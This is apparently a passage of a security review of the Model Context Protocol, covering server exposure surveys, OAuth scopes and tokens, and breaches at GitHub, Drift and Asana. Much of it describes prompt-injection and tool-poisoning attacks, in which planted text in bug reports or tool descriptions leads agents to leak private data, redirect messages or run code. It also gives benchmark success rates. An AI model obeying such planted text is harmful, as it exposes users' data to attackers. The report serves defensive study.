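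Servers listed in public directories seem to last longer. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security company OX Security examined 5,095 hostnames from three MCP registries and found that just over 2% no longer led anywhere. This is a looser test, because a hostname can keep working after the MCP server behind it has gone. Some of the lapsed names were for sale, so a buyer could impersonate the server that used to be there.

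### Why the counts differ

Padilla's 91.8% may look like more than twice the 40.55% from Zhou and colleagues, but the two figures measure different things. Padilla's discussion calls its 91.8% a rate of "unauthenticated servers", although the paper's own results list static tokens and API keys among the methods in use. A server that requires an API key has authentication but no OAuth. The matching figure from Zhou and colleagues adds their open servers to those with static keys:

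40.55% + 29.00% = 69.55%

That leaves a gap of about 22 percentage points, much of which could come from how Padilla selected servers. Padilla tested only servers that answered an opening message sent without credentials, which would have excluded protected servers that refused the message for lack of a token.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 30.45% of all servers use OAuth, as Zhou and colleagues found, that four in five of those refuse the opening message, and that every other server answers it. The share without OAuth among the servers left would be

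0.6955 / (0.6955 + 0.2 × 0.3045) ≈ 0.92

or about 92%, almost exactly Padilla's result. Nobody has measured how many OAuth servers refuse the opening message, so this shows only that selection could account for the whole gap. The choice of sources could contribute too. Code-hosting sites and free hosting platforms probably lead to more hobby projects than a search by network address does.

The order reverses for servers with no authentication. In Padilla's largest scan, 106 of 464 servers (22.8%) required no credential, well below the 40.55% in Zhou and colleagues. Padilla selected servers that respond to unknown callers, which should have raised the figure. It is probably lower because Padilla used a stricter definition, counting a server as open only if it required no credential for a direct tool call. Many servers show their list of tools to anyone but refuse to run them without a credential.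 Zhou and colleagues relied on an automated probe and avoided calling sensitive tools at scale, so their open group may include some of these servers. Padilla's 22.8% is also not entirely consistent with the paper's ethics section, which states that none of the servers tested required authentication.

*MCP Server Security Best Practices (2026)* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives more recent data, based on checks by the server directory AllMCPs. On 30 November 2026, 4,664 of the directory's 8,774 remote servers (53%) gave their full list of tools to a caller without credentials. Another 34% enforced OAuth and 6% used API keys, which leaves about 7% unclassified. Among servers with an "official" or owner-verified badge, 44% enforced OAuth.

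Two security companies have measured the same thing in other groups of servers. In April, Censys counted the services that completed an opening exchange with its scanner, and 11,379 of them (91%) listed at least one tool. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* covers servers that organisations had left reachable from the internet. About 70% of these servers returned their full list of tools to an anonymous caller, and about 42% returned real data when the researchers called a tool.

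| Source | Servers counted | Open without credentials | Without OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973, from internet search engines | 40.55% offered tools | 69.55% |
| Padilla | 464 in the largest scan, 414 tested | 22.8% of the 464 required no credential for tool calls | 91.8% of the 414 |
| Aleinikov | 8,774, from a directory | 53% listed tools | up to 66% |
| Censys | 12,520 that completed an opening exchange | 91% listed tools | not reported |
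| Wiz | Exposed servers in cloud environments | about 70% listed tools, about 42% returned data | not reported |

In both of the broadest samples, from Zhou and colleagues and from Aleinikov, about two-thirds of remote servers lack OAuth and around half show their tools to anyone. A directory attracts public services whose operators want users, while an internet search also finds private ones, so the rise from 40.55% to 53% between May and November does not show that servers became less secure.

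Wiz and Censys also disagree about which version of MCP exposed servers use, probably because of how they scanned. Wiz found that nearly all used the original version from November 2024. Censys found that version on 8.3% of services and the March 2025 version on 89.4%. Client and server agree on a version in their opening exchange, so the result can depend on which version the scanner requests.

Older counts are less useful and are sometimes misreported. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reported that the security company Knostic had found 1,862 exposed MCP servers and checked 119 by hand, all of which listed their tools without authentication. (Zhou and colleagues tested a different 119.) Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* misreported this as 1,862 servers that required no authentication. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the security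 company Bitsight had found roughly 1,000 exposed servers with no authorisation. Censys had recorded over 21,000 MCP servers by 6 May 2026, but much of the increase over earlier counts reflects better detection, because Censys had only begun scanning for them on 24 April.

### How much harm exposure implies

A server without authentication can be reasonable. Anthropic requires OAuth for servers in its directory only if they need authentication, and a weather service or a public manual may not need it. Tenable's *MCP Server Unauthenticated Access* (2025), an entry in a commercial security scanner, rates such access as "info" and advises operators to confirm that it is intended and exposes nothing sensitive.

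Wiz has the most useful figures on harm because its researchers called tools instead of only listing them. About 70% of the exposed servers listed their tools, and about 10% gave access to a sensitive system. If all the sensitive servers were among those that listed tools, about one in seven of the servers listing tools was sensitive. Wiz sells cloud security products and gives neither the number of servers nor its definition of "sensitive", so the proportion is approximate. Zhou and colleagues also found mostly harmless servers and one serious leak, but do not say how many servers they examined.

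Even if only a small proportion of servers fail to check who is calling, some of those failures can be very damaging. Wiz found one server that revealed a named person's retirement-account balance without a login. Another exposed an organisation's internal issue tracker, including security cases and stored credentials. Some servers offered tools to change or delete business records, but Wiz did not call these tools, so it cannot say how many would have worked.

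Tool lists can also make a server look more dangerous than it is. Censys found a server whose name suggested a company's live systems and whose data appeared to include many API keys, spread across 18 machines. None of the data looked genuine, and Censys concluded that the server was most likely a honeypot (a decoy set up to attract and observe attackers) or a made-up test.

Scanners can find a sensitive server that its operator has left open by mistake. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, describes scanners that repeatedly checked one machine for the addresses that unprotected language-model servers use, although the machine ran no such server. Wiz points out that MCP makes such searches easier because one program can query any server and get back a description of everything the server offers.

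The operator may not notice when someone misuses an open server. Many of these servers store their own credentials for a database or another service and use them for every caller. This is the confused deputy problem again, except that the attacker doesn't need prompt injection because the server doesn't authenticate callers. The database receives a valid request with the usual credentials, so no failed login alerts the operator. Wiz therefore recommends preventing misuse, either by requiring authentication before any tool runs or by limiting the stored credentials so that an anonymous caller can't reach anything sensitive.

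## What can an agent do once it has been given access?

Signing in establishes who is calling. What the agent can do next depends mostly on its token's scope and lifetime, and on what the server checks on each request. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. For the invoice task, the agent needs permission to search and read mail and to create calendar events.

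### How an agent gets its permissions

A general-purpose client can't easily apply least privilege because it may connect to a calendar server and then a payroll server, without advance information about the permissions either one uses. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules, a server that rejects a client's first request SHOULD therefore name the scopes needed, and the client then requests those. If the server names none, the client requests every scope the server has published.

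In practice, this leaves least privilege to the server's operator. Clients that get no other guidance start by requesting every permission the operator publishes, whether that is basic read access or everything the server offers. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists publishing every scope as a common mistake, along with using catch-all scopes such as "full-access". It also warns that users may refuse a request that lists too many permissions.

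Since November 2025, a client has also been able to request more permissions during use, which Model Context Protocol calls incremental scope consent. Suppose the assistant can only read mail and the user asks it to archive a message. The mail server rejects the call and identifies the missing scope. The client requests that scope from the authorisation server, which can prompt the user to approve it, and then retries the call with a new token.

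The client doesn't give up its old permissions when it does this. Under the July 2026 rules, it should ask for everything it requested before plus whatever the new operation needs. If *S*₀ is the first set of scopes and *R*₁ to *R*ₙ are the later additions, the request after *n* additions is

*S*ₙ = *S*₀ ∪ *R*₁ ∪ … ∪ *R*ₙ

This set of permissions can only grow. An assistant that archived one message on Monday may still be able to archive mail on Friday, when it only needs to read an invoice. The rule is useful because without it, each new permission could make the client lose an old one, and users would face constant approval pages. But as a result, incremental consent keeps permissions narrow at the start of a connection and is much less effective once the connection has lasted months.

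Scopes also leave some decisions to the server. A scope for reading files doesn't determine which files belong to the caller, so the server has to check ownership on every request. Some developers instead build overly permissive tools and assume the model will call them correctly. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, lists this among the threats specific to MCP.

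### How long the permissions last

The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 rules recommend short-lived access tokens but set no maximum lifetime. They are stricter about refresh tokens, which usually last much longer. For public clients, meaning programs such as desktop applications that can't keep a permanent secret, the rules require authorisation servers to rotate refresh tokens. Each time the client uses its refresh token, it gets a new one and the old one stops working. If a thief has copied the token, either the thief or the real client will eventually present one that no longer works, and the authorisation server can treat this as a sign of theft.

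Broad permissions make a stolen token more damaging and harder to revoke. If one token covers mail, files and billing, revoking it stops all the work that depends on it, so an administrator may hesitate.

### Hardy's compiler

An agent can do harm using permissions it was legitimately given. Norm Hardy described this problem in a short 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*, using an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file for it to write debugging information to. The operators had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it kept statistics on its use. The same directory held the company's billing records.

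One customer told the compiler to write its debugging information to the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

The compiler worked for both the customer and the operators, and each had given it some authority. A file name did not show whose authority the compiler should use to open the file. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. With capabilities, customers could have passed on only the rights they already had.

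The assistant in the invoice example is in a similar position when it reads a stranger's e-mail, but capabilities would help it less than they would have helped at Tymshare. The compiler's only error was in whose authority it used, whereas an agent may also treat data as a request. It could then use a valid capability for the user's calendar to follow instructions in a stranger's message.

### When an MCP server is the deputy

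An MCP server can be a confused deputy too, without any model making a mistake. This can happen when the server accepts tokens from its own clients and is also a client of another company's service. Suppose the calendar server creates video meetings through a separate video company, where it has one fixed identity that it uses for everybody. The security guidance from Model Context Protocol describes how authority can then reach the wrong program:

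1. The user connects the assistant. The video company asks whether the calendar server may create meetings, the user agrees, and the company stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember the answer.
2. A hostile program registers with the calendar server as a new client, and its operator persuades the user to open a link that starts a sign-in.
3. The video company sees the calendar server's usual identity and the stored cookie. It skips the consent page, because as far as it can tell the user has already agreed.
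4. The calendar server receives the video company's approval and issues its own authorisation code to the hostile program.
5. The hostile program exchanges that code for a token and can now use the calendar server, and the video account behind it, as the user.

The calendar server never requested the user's consent for the new program. The video company couldn't have requested it, because it doesn't know that the calendar server has more than one client. The calendar server must therefore show its own consent page first. The page must name the program, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the result, and the server must record each approval as applying only to that program.

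Most of the OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested had a second sign-in of this kind, but that does not show how many skipped the consent check.

### Why a server must not pass a token on

The calendar server could avoid the second sign-in by forwarding the assistant's token to the video company. MCP forbids this practice, known as token passthrough, partly because the video company might assume the token has already been checked.

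Passthrough also makes records less useful to investigators. The calendar server may be unable to read another company's token, and then it can't tell its clients apart. The video company's logs may attribute the requests to someone other than the server that sent them. A thief with a stolen token could also send requests through the calendar server, which would forward them without detecting the theft.

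Separate tokens avoid these problems but give the calendar server more responsibility. Its token for the video company may cover many users' meetings, and the video company has to rely on the server to request only the right ones. The guidance warns server developers against relying on a token's scopes without doing their own authorisation checks.

### The GitHub case

GitHub is a website where programmers store code in public or private repositories. Anyone can file a bug report, called an issue, on a public repository. In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* showed that a stranger's issue on a user's public repository could lead an agent to publish information from that user's private repositories.

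The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a simple game and several private ones with personal information. They connected Claude Desktop to the account through GitHub's official MCP server and posted an issue containing a prompt injection in the public repository. A user then asked the agent, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at that repository's open issues. The agent read the issue, fetched material from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one. This disclosed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

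Every request was within the agent's permissions. By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to always allow calls and stop watching them.

The NSA misleadingly attributes the disclosure to "malicious or compromised tools". The researchers stress that the attack works with entirely trustworthy tools and that the GitHub server's code contained no flaw. The NSA also says that users had granted blanket access across public and private repositories, which is correct and more useful.

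A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the disclosure, because GitHub would have rejected the request for private files. The agent could still have done this task, since the user asked only about that repository. Other tasks require broader access. For example, a programmer who wants to know why a public library fails inside a private application needs an agent that can read both. With narrow tokens, the programmer would have to change the agent's permissions for that job or do the comparison by hand.

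A read-only token for all the repositories would have blocked the pull request while still letting the agent read private files. But the agent could not have proposed code changes, which is much of the reason to connect it to GitHub. It might still have leaked what it read through another connected tool.

Invariant Labs proposed a rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session. A separate program checks each call against the rule, so the user can keep a broad token and work on different repositories in different sessions. The rule would have stopped the demonstration at the first request for a private repository, but it would also stop the programmer from comparing the library with the application. The company sells software that enforces such rules, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that ordinary token permissions are too rigid, though the comparison example suggests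 that it has a point.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its remote MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access keys, and block any call containing one unless the user chose to proceed. GitHub presented this as a protection against prompt injection, but it would not have stopped the disclosure the researchers demonstrated, because a salary and a plan to move abroad don't look like access keys. GitHub acknowledged that the scan "won't stop non-secret data leaks" and advised users to limit their tokens' permissions. According to Granados, GitHub's 2026 server still scans for secrets.

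A database can be vulnerable to the same attack. The Coalition for Secure AI cites a Supabase demonstration in which text in a customer's support ticket could lead a coding assistant to expose private tables. The assistant's MCP server had direct access to the whole database. If the server had used an account that could read only the tables needed for support work, the other tables would have stayed private whatever the model did.

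### Salesloft Drift and Asana

The worst recorded access failures happened without anyone deceiving a model. Drift, a chat product owned by the sales software company Salesloft, answers visitors on companies' websites and can send information from those chats to the companies' Salesforce accounts, which store customer records. To do this, Drift held OAuth tokens for each company that had connected it.

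Google's threat intelligence team reported in August 2025 that an attacker had used stolen Drift tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and access keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Salesloft later said the attacker had accessed its GitHub account from March to June before taking the tokens from Drift's cloud systems.

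Salesforce received valid tokens for an integration its customers had approved, so authentication and authorisation both succeeded. Nothing in the requests proved that they came from Drift. Narrower scopes would probably have reduced the damage. The exported records included support cases, where customers sometimes paste passwords, and many companies may not have needed a website chat tool to read those cases. Shorter-lived access tokens would have helped less, because an attacker who also has the refresh tokens can keep getting new access tokens.

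The failure at Asana, which makes project management software, was on the server's side. Asana opened an MCP server to customers on 1 May 2025 and on 4 June found a fault that could expose one organisation's data to MCP users in another. It took the server offline and restored it about two weeks later. The Coalition for Secure AI attributes the fault to a flaw in tenant isolation, the separation between customers who share a system, and says it affected up to 1,000 organisations.

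In Asana's case, a user with a genuine, suitably scoped token could ask an ordinary question, and the server did not ensure that its answer contained only data from that user's organisation. A narrower token or a more careful model would not reliably have prevented this, since the user may only have asked to see some tasks.

Authorisation can also fail between users of a single site. The Coalition for Secure AI lists a flaw in AI Engine, a plugin for the website software WordPress, that let users gain higher privileges through MCP. The flaw affected more than 100,000 sites, and the developer fixed it in June 2025.

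### The NSA's criticisms

In May 2026, the NSA criticised MCP for leaving access control largely to implementers. It said that many servers that authenticate callers don't separate permission to read data from permission to create, change or delete it. MCP also had no way for a client and server to exchange role-based permissions when they connect. Role-based permissions are assigned to jobs, such as accountant or support agent, and each person gets the permissions of their job.

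The agency also objected that MCP relied on bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, even though its core specification "does not mandate any requirement for lifecycle management". It said that refresh, revocation and control of reuse were missing.

That last statement is too strong. The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, which NSA cites, already required authorisation servers to rotate refresh tokens for public clients, under its rules on token theft. It also included incremental scope consent, which gives a server a standard way to ask for separate permission before a change. But a server can ignore that option and define a single scope for everything, so the criticism of permissions mostly stands.

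| NSA's criticism | November 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Access control is optional | Optional | Optional |
| No exchange of role-based permissions | Scopes, but no roles | Scopes, but no roles |
| No required expiry for access tokens | Short lifetime recommended | Short lifetime recommended |
| No control of refresh | Rotation required for public clients | Rotation required for public clients |
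| No rule on revocation | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| No defined link between a session and an identity | Servers may assign session identifiers | No sessions in the protocol |

The July version of Model Context Protocol made a substantial change only to sessions, which it removed. Earlier versions let a server give a client a session identifier that linked the client's requests, and an attacker who stole the identifier might be able to take over the session. A server that needs to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping cart, now issues a handle, which is a string that the model passes back as an ordinary input.

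Kale (2026), who builds agent systems, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that this opens a new route for attackers, because anyone who can read or insert text in the conversation could obtain or plant a valid handle. This is a real risk on a carelessly built server, but the title overstates it. Under the Model Context Protocol's guidance, servers MUST NOT treat possession of a handle as authentication, and SHOULD tie each handle to the user whose token came with the original request. A stolen handle is useless to another user if the server ties it this way, but otherwise one customer may reach another's data, much as at Asana.

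An optional extension partly addresses the question of roles. In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Carleton (2026) announced in June, a month after the NSA document, that the extension was stable. It lets a company's identity provider, the service employees use to sign in to their work accounts, control which MCP servers each person may use, and this can depend on the person's role or group. Granados describes how access can then change when an employee joins, moves department or leaves.

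When an employee signs in to the AI application, the identity provider issues a signed statement for one particular authorisation server. The client exchanges the statement for an access token, which the MCP server's own authorisation server still issues, so that server keeps control over what the token permits. According to Model Context Protocol, Okta was the only supported identity provider at launch, the clients included Claude and Visual Studio Code, and the servers included Asana.

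The extension removes the separate consent page for each server, which reduces friction and prevents some mistakes, such as connecting a personal account to a work tool. But an employee's assistant may then have access to every approved server from the first sign-in, including servers the employee never uses. If a prompt injection misleads the assistant, it can misuse more servers. An administrator can limit this risk by approving fewer servers for each role, but the extension doesn't require it.

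### Giving agents their own identity

In all of these arrangements, the agent acts with a user's authority. The calendar server receives a token for the user's account and the name of a client program, and may not be able to tell whether the user or an agent chose the action. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) treats delegated authority and agent identity as complex, long-term questions. MCP's maintainers have since made both a priority. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra, 2026), published in August 2026, listed agent identity among the subjects that had matured enough to prioritize.

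The current rules assume that a person with a browser is present to give consent. According to the roadmap from Model Context Protocol, the caller is increasingly an agent that runs in the cloud for a user who is away, or that starts other agents to do part of its work. Existing servers handle such agents with pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens. The maintainers plan to build on several existing standards instead:

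- Workload identity federation lets the cloud platform that runs an agent vouch for it, so nobody has to paste in a permanent key.
- Token exchange lets an agent trade its token for one with different or narrower permissions. The new token can name both the user and the agent that acts for the user.
- Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties a token to a private cryptographic key. The client signs each request with the key, so the token alone is no use to a thief.

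With token exchange, the invoice assistant could give a second agent a token that only allows it to read mail and expires in ten minutes. The mail server's log would show which agent made each search and for whom, and an administrator could cut off that agent without signing the user out of everything.

These measures would have helped in some of the cases above. DPoP might have made the stolen Drift tokens useless, but only if Drift kept its keys where the attacker couldn't reach them, and the attacker was already inside its cloud systems. In the GitHub case, giving the agent its own identity would have made the log clearer but wouldn't have prevented the disclosure, because the right agent made every request. A narrower delegated token could have prevented it, provided that something other than the misled model set the token's scope.

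The Model Context Protocol project now aims to publish the next version of its specification on 30 March 2027, instead of December 2026. The roadmap describes its contents as current thinking, not firm commitments. The working group on agent identity was still forming in November, and it was still only under discussion how servers could tell whether an agent had a person present or was running alone.

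## How can a server's own text change what an agent does?

In the GitHub case, the attacker's text reached the agent in a bug report. A malicious server can reach the agent more directly, because the model reads the server's descriptions of its own tools before the user asks for anything.

### How one server's text affects another's tools

As in the invoice example, the host adds the tool descriptions from every connected server to the model's context, which is all the text the model works from. According to *MCP*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, Claude does this each time it starts. The descriptions go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's first message.

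Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that a server's text can weaken the protection users get from approving tool calls, because the model has read every tool description before it proposes a call. The security company tested a tool whose description contained a harmful instruction about running commands. Claude Desktop and the other clients tested followed that instruction while using other tools.

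Suppose the user in the invoice example adds a third server, for weather forecasts, and one of its descriptions includes a sentence about how to create calendar events. The weather server has no calendar token and never contacts the calendar server. But the model reads that sentence before it writes a calendar call, and the host sends the call with the calendar token. Preventing this would require a check that each description concerns only its own server's tools. MCP has no such check, and one would be hard to write because legitimate descriptions sometimes mention other tools.

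Attackers can influence an agent through a server in three main ways:

- Poisoned descriptions. The attacker runs a server, or alters what an honest one publishes, and puts instructions in a tool's description. The host passes them to the model unchecked. Nobody has to call the tool.
- Poisoned results. The attacker gets text into data that an honest tool returns, as in the GitHub case. The agent has to call the tool first.
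- Tool-name collisions. A malicious server offers a tool with the same name as a trusted server's tool. If the host identifies tools by name alone, it may send the call, and the user's data, to the wrong server.

A name collision can work even if the model never follows a hostile instruction, because the host misdirects the call. The host can prevent this by adding the server's name to each tool's name, but that doesn't stop a poisoned description, which can refer to the trusted tool by its full name. Commentators sometimes confuse the two attacks. kayssel's *MCP Security* illustrates name collisions with Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, but the malicious tool there had a distinct name.

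### The WhatsApp demonstration

In April 2025, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* introduced the term "tool poisoning" and showed a malicious server changing how an agent used a trusted one. The researchers connected Cursor, an AI code editor, to a trusted server for sending e-mail and a malicious server offering a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description made Cursor send every e-mail to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient.

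Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) followed on 7 April. This time the trusted server gave the agent access to the user's WhatsApp messages, and the malicious one offered a "fact of the day" tool. The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it. The second time the malicious server started, it supplied a new description with instructions about WhatsApp, and the client did not tell the user about the change. When the user next sent a message, the agent redirected it to the attacker's number and added the user's chat history, even though the fact-of-the-day tool never ran.

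The user had to confirm the outgoing message, but the confirmation box showed an unfamiliar phone number instead of a contact's name, and the chat history was visible only if the user scrolled sideways. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help because the message came from the user's own account. Sandboxing the malicious server wouldn't have helped either, because its code only supplied text.

Two days later, Invariant Labs added a test that needed no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message. When the agent listed recent chats, it read the message and leaked the user's contacts. This attack was slightly harder, and the researchers had to adapt their text before it worked. They suggest models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, perhaps because of how developers train the models.

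### MCPTox

These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but not how often it works. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025) was the first large study to measure this. It used 353 tools from at least 45 real MCP servers and 1,348 test cases written with the help of language models. Each test added one poisoned tool to a server's genuine list and gave the model an ordinary request. An attack counted as successful only if the model responded by calling one of the genuine tools to carry out the harmful action.

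On average, 36.5% of the attacks succeeded. The average covers 20 settings across 16 models, because four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 were each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning. Success rates ranged from 5.1%, for a mid-sized Qwen3 model without reasoning, to 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

The most effective attacks, which succeeded 46.7% of the time, changed an input to a tool call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an e-mail. Attacks meant to make the agent take an unrelated action succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user asked for the function the poisoned tool claimed to offer, and 26.7% when the user asked for something else. The higher rate for altered inputs makes sense because the call still looks much like what the user requested.

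Models almost never refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. Wang and colleagues attribute this to safety training that focuses on harmful content, whereas these attacks use legitimate tools for ordinary operations such as reading a file. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the instruction. In another 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. The researchers count this as a failure because the attack was meant to stay hidden, but it is still unsafe for the user.

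MCPTox also tested attack texts from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark for poisoned results, by moving them into tool descriptions. On the smallest Qwen3 model, these texts succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning and never without it, compared with 41.8% and 14.0% for the texts written for MCPTox. A tool result is the newest text in the context when the model decides what to do next, while a description is one entry in a long list. Together with Invariant Labs' experience, this suggests that an attack written for one position may not work in the other, so a model's resistance to poisoned results is a poor predictor of its resistance to poisoned descriptions.

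### MCP-TDP

MCPTox recorded the calls that models proposed. For the MCP-TDP benchmark, described in *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) let agents carry out their calls in a sandbox, then looked for effects such as a changed file or a record of data leaving the machine. Scripts collected the evidence and people checked it. The researchers ran each of the 32 cases five times on each of eight models.

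Average attack success rates ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agents also completed the user's own request at least 91.8% of the time on average, so a user would often have seen no sign of the attack.

Attacks through a familiar tool with an altered description succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 82.8% for attacks through a newly added tool. Liu and colleagues infer that agents trust familiar tools more. That may be right, but the two groups seem to have contained different cases, and the gap could also exist because some harmful actions are easier to induce than others.

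The decimals in these results deserve little weight. With 160 runs per model, the highest possible rate below 100% is 159 out of 160, or 99.4%, yet the paper reports several rates of 99.8%. Other rates match fractions of a small number of cases, such as 81.3% for 13 out of 16. The benchmark can distinguish a model that usually obeys from one that often doesn't, but not a rate of 98% from one of 99.8%.

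Liu and colleagues tested a guardrail, a filter that screens text for malicious content, on two of the eight models. It was based on Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. The attack success rate fell by 15.3 percentage points to 84.4% for GPT-4o, but rose by 1.8 points to 99.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers call this the "Firewall Fallacy" and suggest that the filter may have interfered with Gemini's own tendency to refuse.

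A rise of 1.8 points is about three runs in 160, which could easily be chance. The test does show that this filter left both models very exposed. The researchers' plausible explanation is that the filter looks for open malice, while a poisoned description presents the harmful step as something the tool needs to work. But a test of one filter on two models is weak evidence about guardrails designed for this attack.

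Some agents, mainly DeepSeek and Claude models, noticed what they had done and reversed it. For example, an agent deleted a file, saw that this conflicted with the user's request, and restored the file without being asked. Liu and colleagues consider this a promising defence, but they describe it from the agents' logs and do not report how often it happened. It also can't undo some harms, such as sending someone a password.

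### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The average across MCP-TDP's eight models is about 88%, against 36.5% in MCPTox. Part of the gap comes from the choice of models. MCPTox included several older or smaller ones with low rates, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo at 14.9% and Llama 3.1 8B at 14.1%. Four models appear in both studies, and all of them did worse in MCP-TDP:

| Model | MCPTox | MCP-TDP |
|---|---|---|
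| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.9% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 56.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 58.5% with reasoning, 23.7% without | 72.3% |

These four models average 84% in MCP-TDP and either 46% or 55% in MCPTox, depending on the Qwen3 figure used. Since the models are the same, the gap of roughly 30 to 40 points must come from the tests.

MCPTox and MCP-TDP probably got different results largely because they defined a successful attack differently. In MCPTox, the agent had to misuse a different tool instead of using the poisoned one. In MCP-TDP, the poisoned tool could be the one the user's task required, with the harmful action presented as part of its normal procedure, so an agent that simply followed the tool's instructions would fail the test. MCP-TDP's agents could also work through several steps, which gave them more opportunities to take the harmful action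 than a single response would.

Judging by physical effects is the stricter standard, because a call that a model proposes may fail when the agent makes it, so that standard does not explain the higher rates. The choice of cases also matters, because 32 scenarios designed for a sandbox can be much more persuasive on average than 1,348 produced largely from templates. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often agents follow poisoned descriptions in ordinary use, where most descriptions are harmless and attackers don't know exactly which other tools are connected.

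Both studies are also now historical. MCP-TDP appeared in May 2026, but its models, like those in MCPTox, date from 2025 or earlier.

### Models released in 2026

The best baseline for newer models comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, mostly from late 2025. The attackers controlled part of a tool result, file or web page, and had to cause a harmful action and hide it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

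These rates are far below those of MCPTox, but they count every failed attempt by attackers who were still experimenting. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. In other respects the competition favoured the attackers, who could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause.

Gray Swan turned the most transferable attacks into a benchmark, and developers now report results on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports an attack success rate of 0.1% after one try and 1.0% after fifteen. In the tool-use scenarios, which are the closest to MCP, the rate was 0.0% after fifteen tries. The most resistant model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

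Scores from different months are not directly comparable because Gray Swan keeps adding attacks to the benchmark. In July, The Decoder reported a score of 2.0% after fifteen tries for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. By September, with 670 new attacks in the benchmark, Anthropic reported a score of 4.8% for Opus 5.

Results from a fixed set of attacks are also weak evidence of how well a model resists an attacker who can learn. Anthropic's card therefore includes results from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models with reasoning switched on. The last column shows the results with "probes" added, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

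| Model | Older Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 resisted 97% of attempts by one attacker but only 9% by a stronger one in the same scenarios. Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a stress test, since real attackers usually can't practise on their target or try 200 times without anyone noticing. That reasoning applies more to strangers who send e-mails than to people who publish plugins, because a plugin's publisher can install the same client at home and practise on it.

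The figures for Fable 5.1 partly reflect the older Opus 4.8, which handles requests that a safety classifier flags as possibly related to cybersecurity. In the stronger test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through that model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Users get the combined system, though, so the relevant figure for them is 56.87% when the probes are off.

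Progress against attacks has been clearest for agents that operate a graphical interface by mouse and keyboard. In February, according to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in this setting succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. In September, two of 2,800 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded (0.07%), though the tests may have differed.

OpenAI's results are harder to compare because they come from its own test environments. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in August, attacks that hid instructions in material such as web pages and tool responses succeeded against the GPT-5.6 models 2.94% to 3.77% of the time. When the attacker wrote to one of these models directly, as a user, the success rate was about 0.05%.

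Independent tests are much smaller. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet (2026) ran ten trials in which a user asked Claude Fable 5 to summarise a simple code repository. In some, poisoned tool results led the agent to run untrusted code without asking. In two, the agent inspected the code more carefully and refused, and safety classifiers reacted in four. The researcher judged Fable 5 probably more robust than Opus 4.8.

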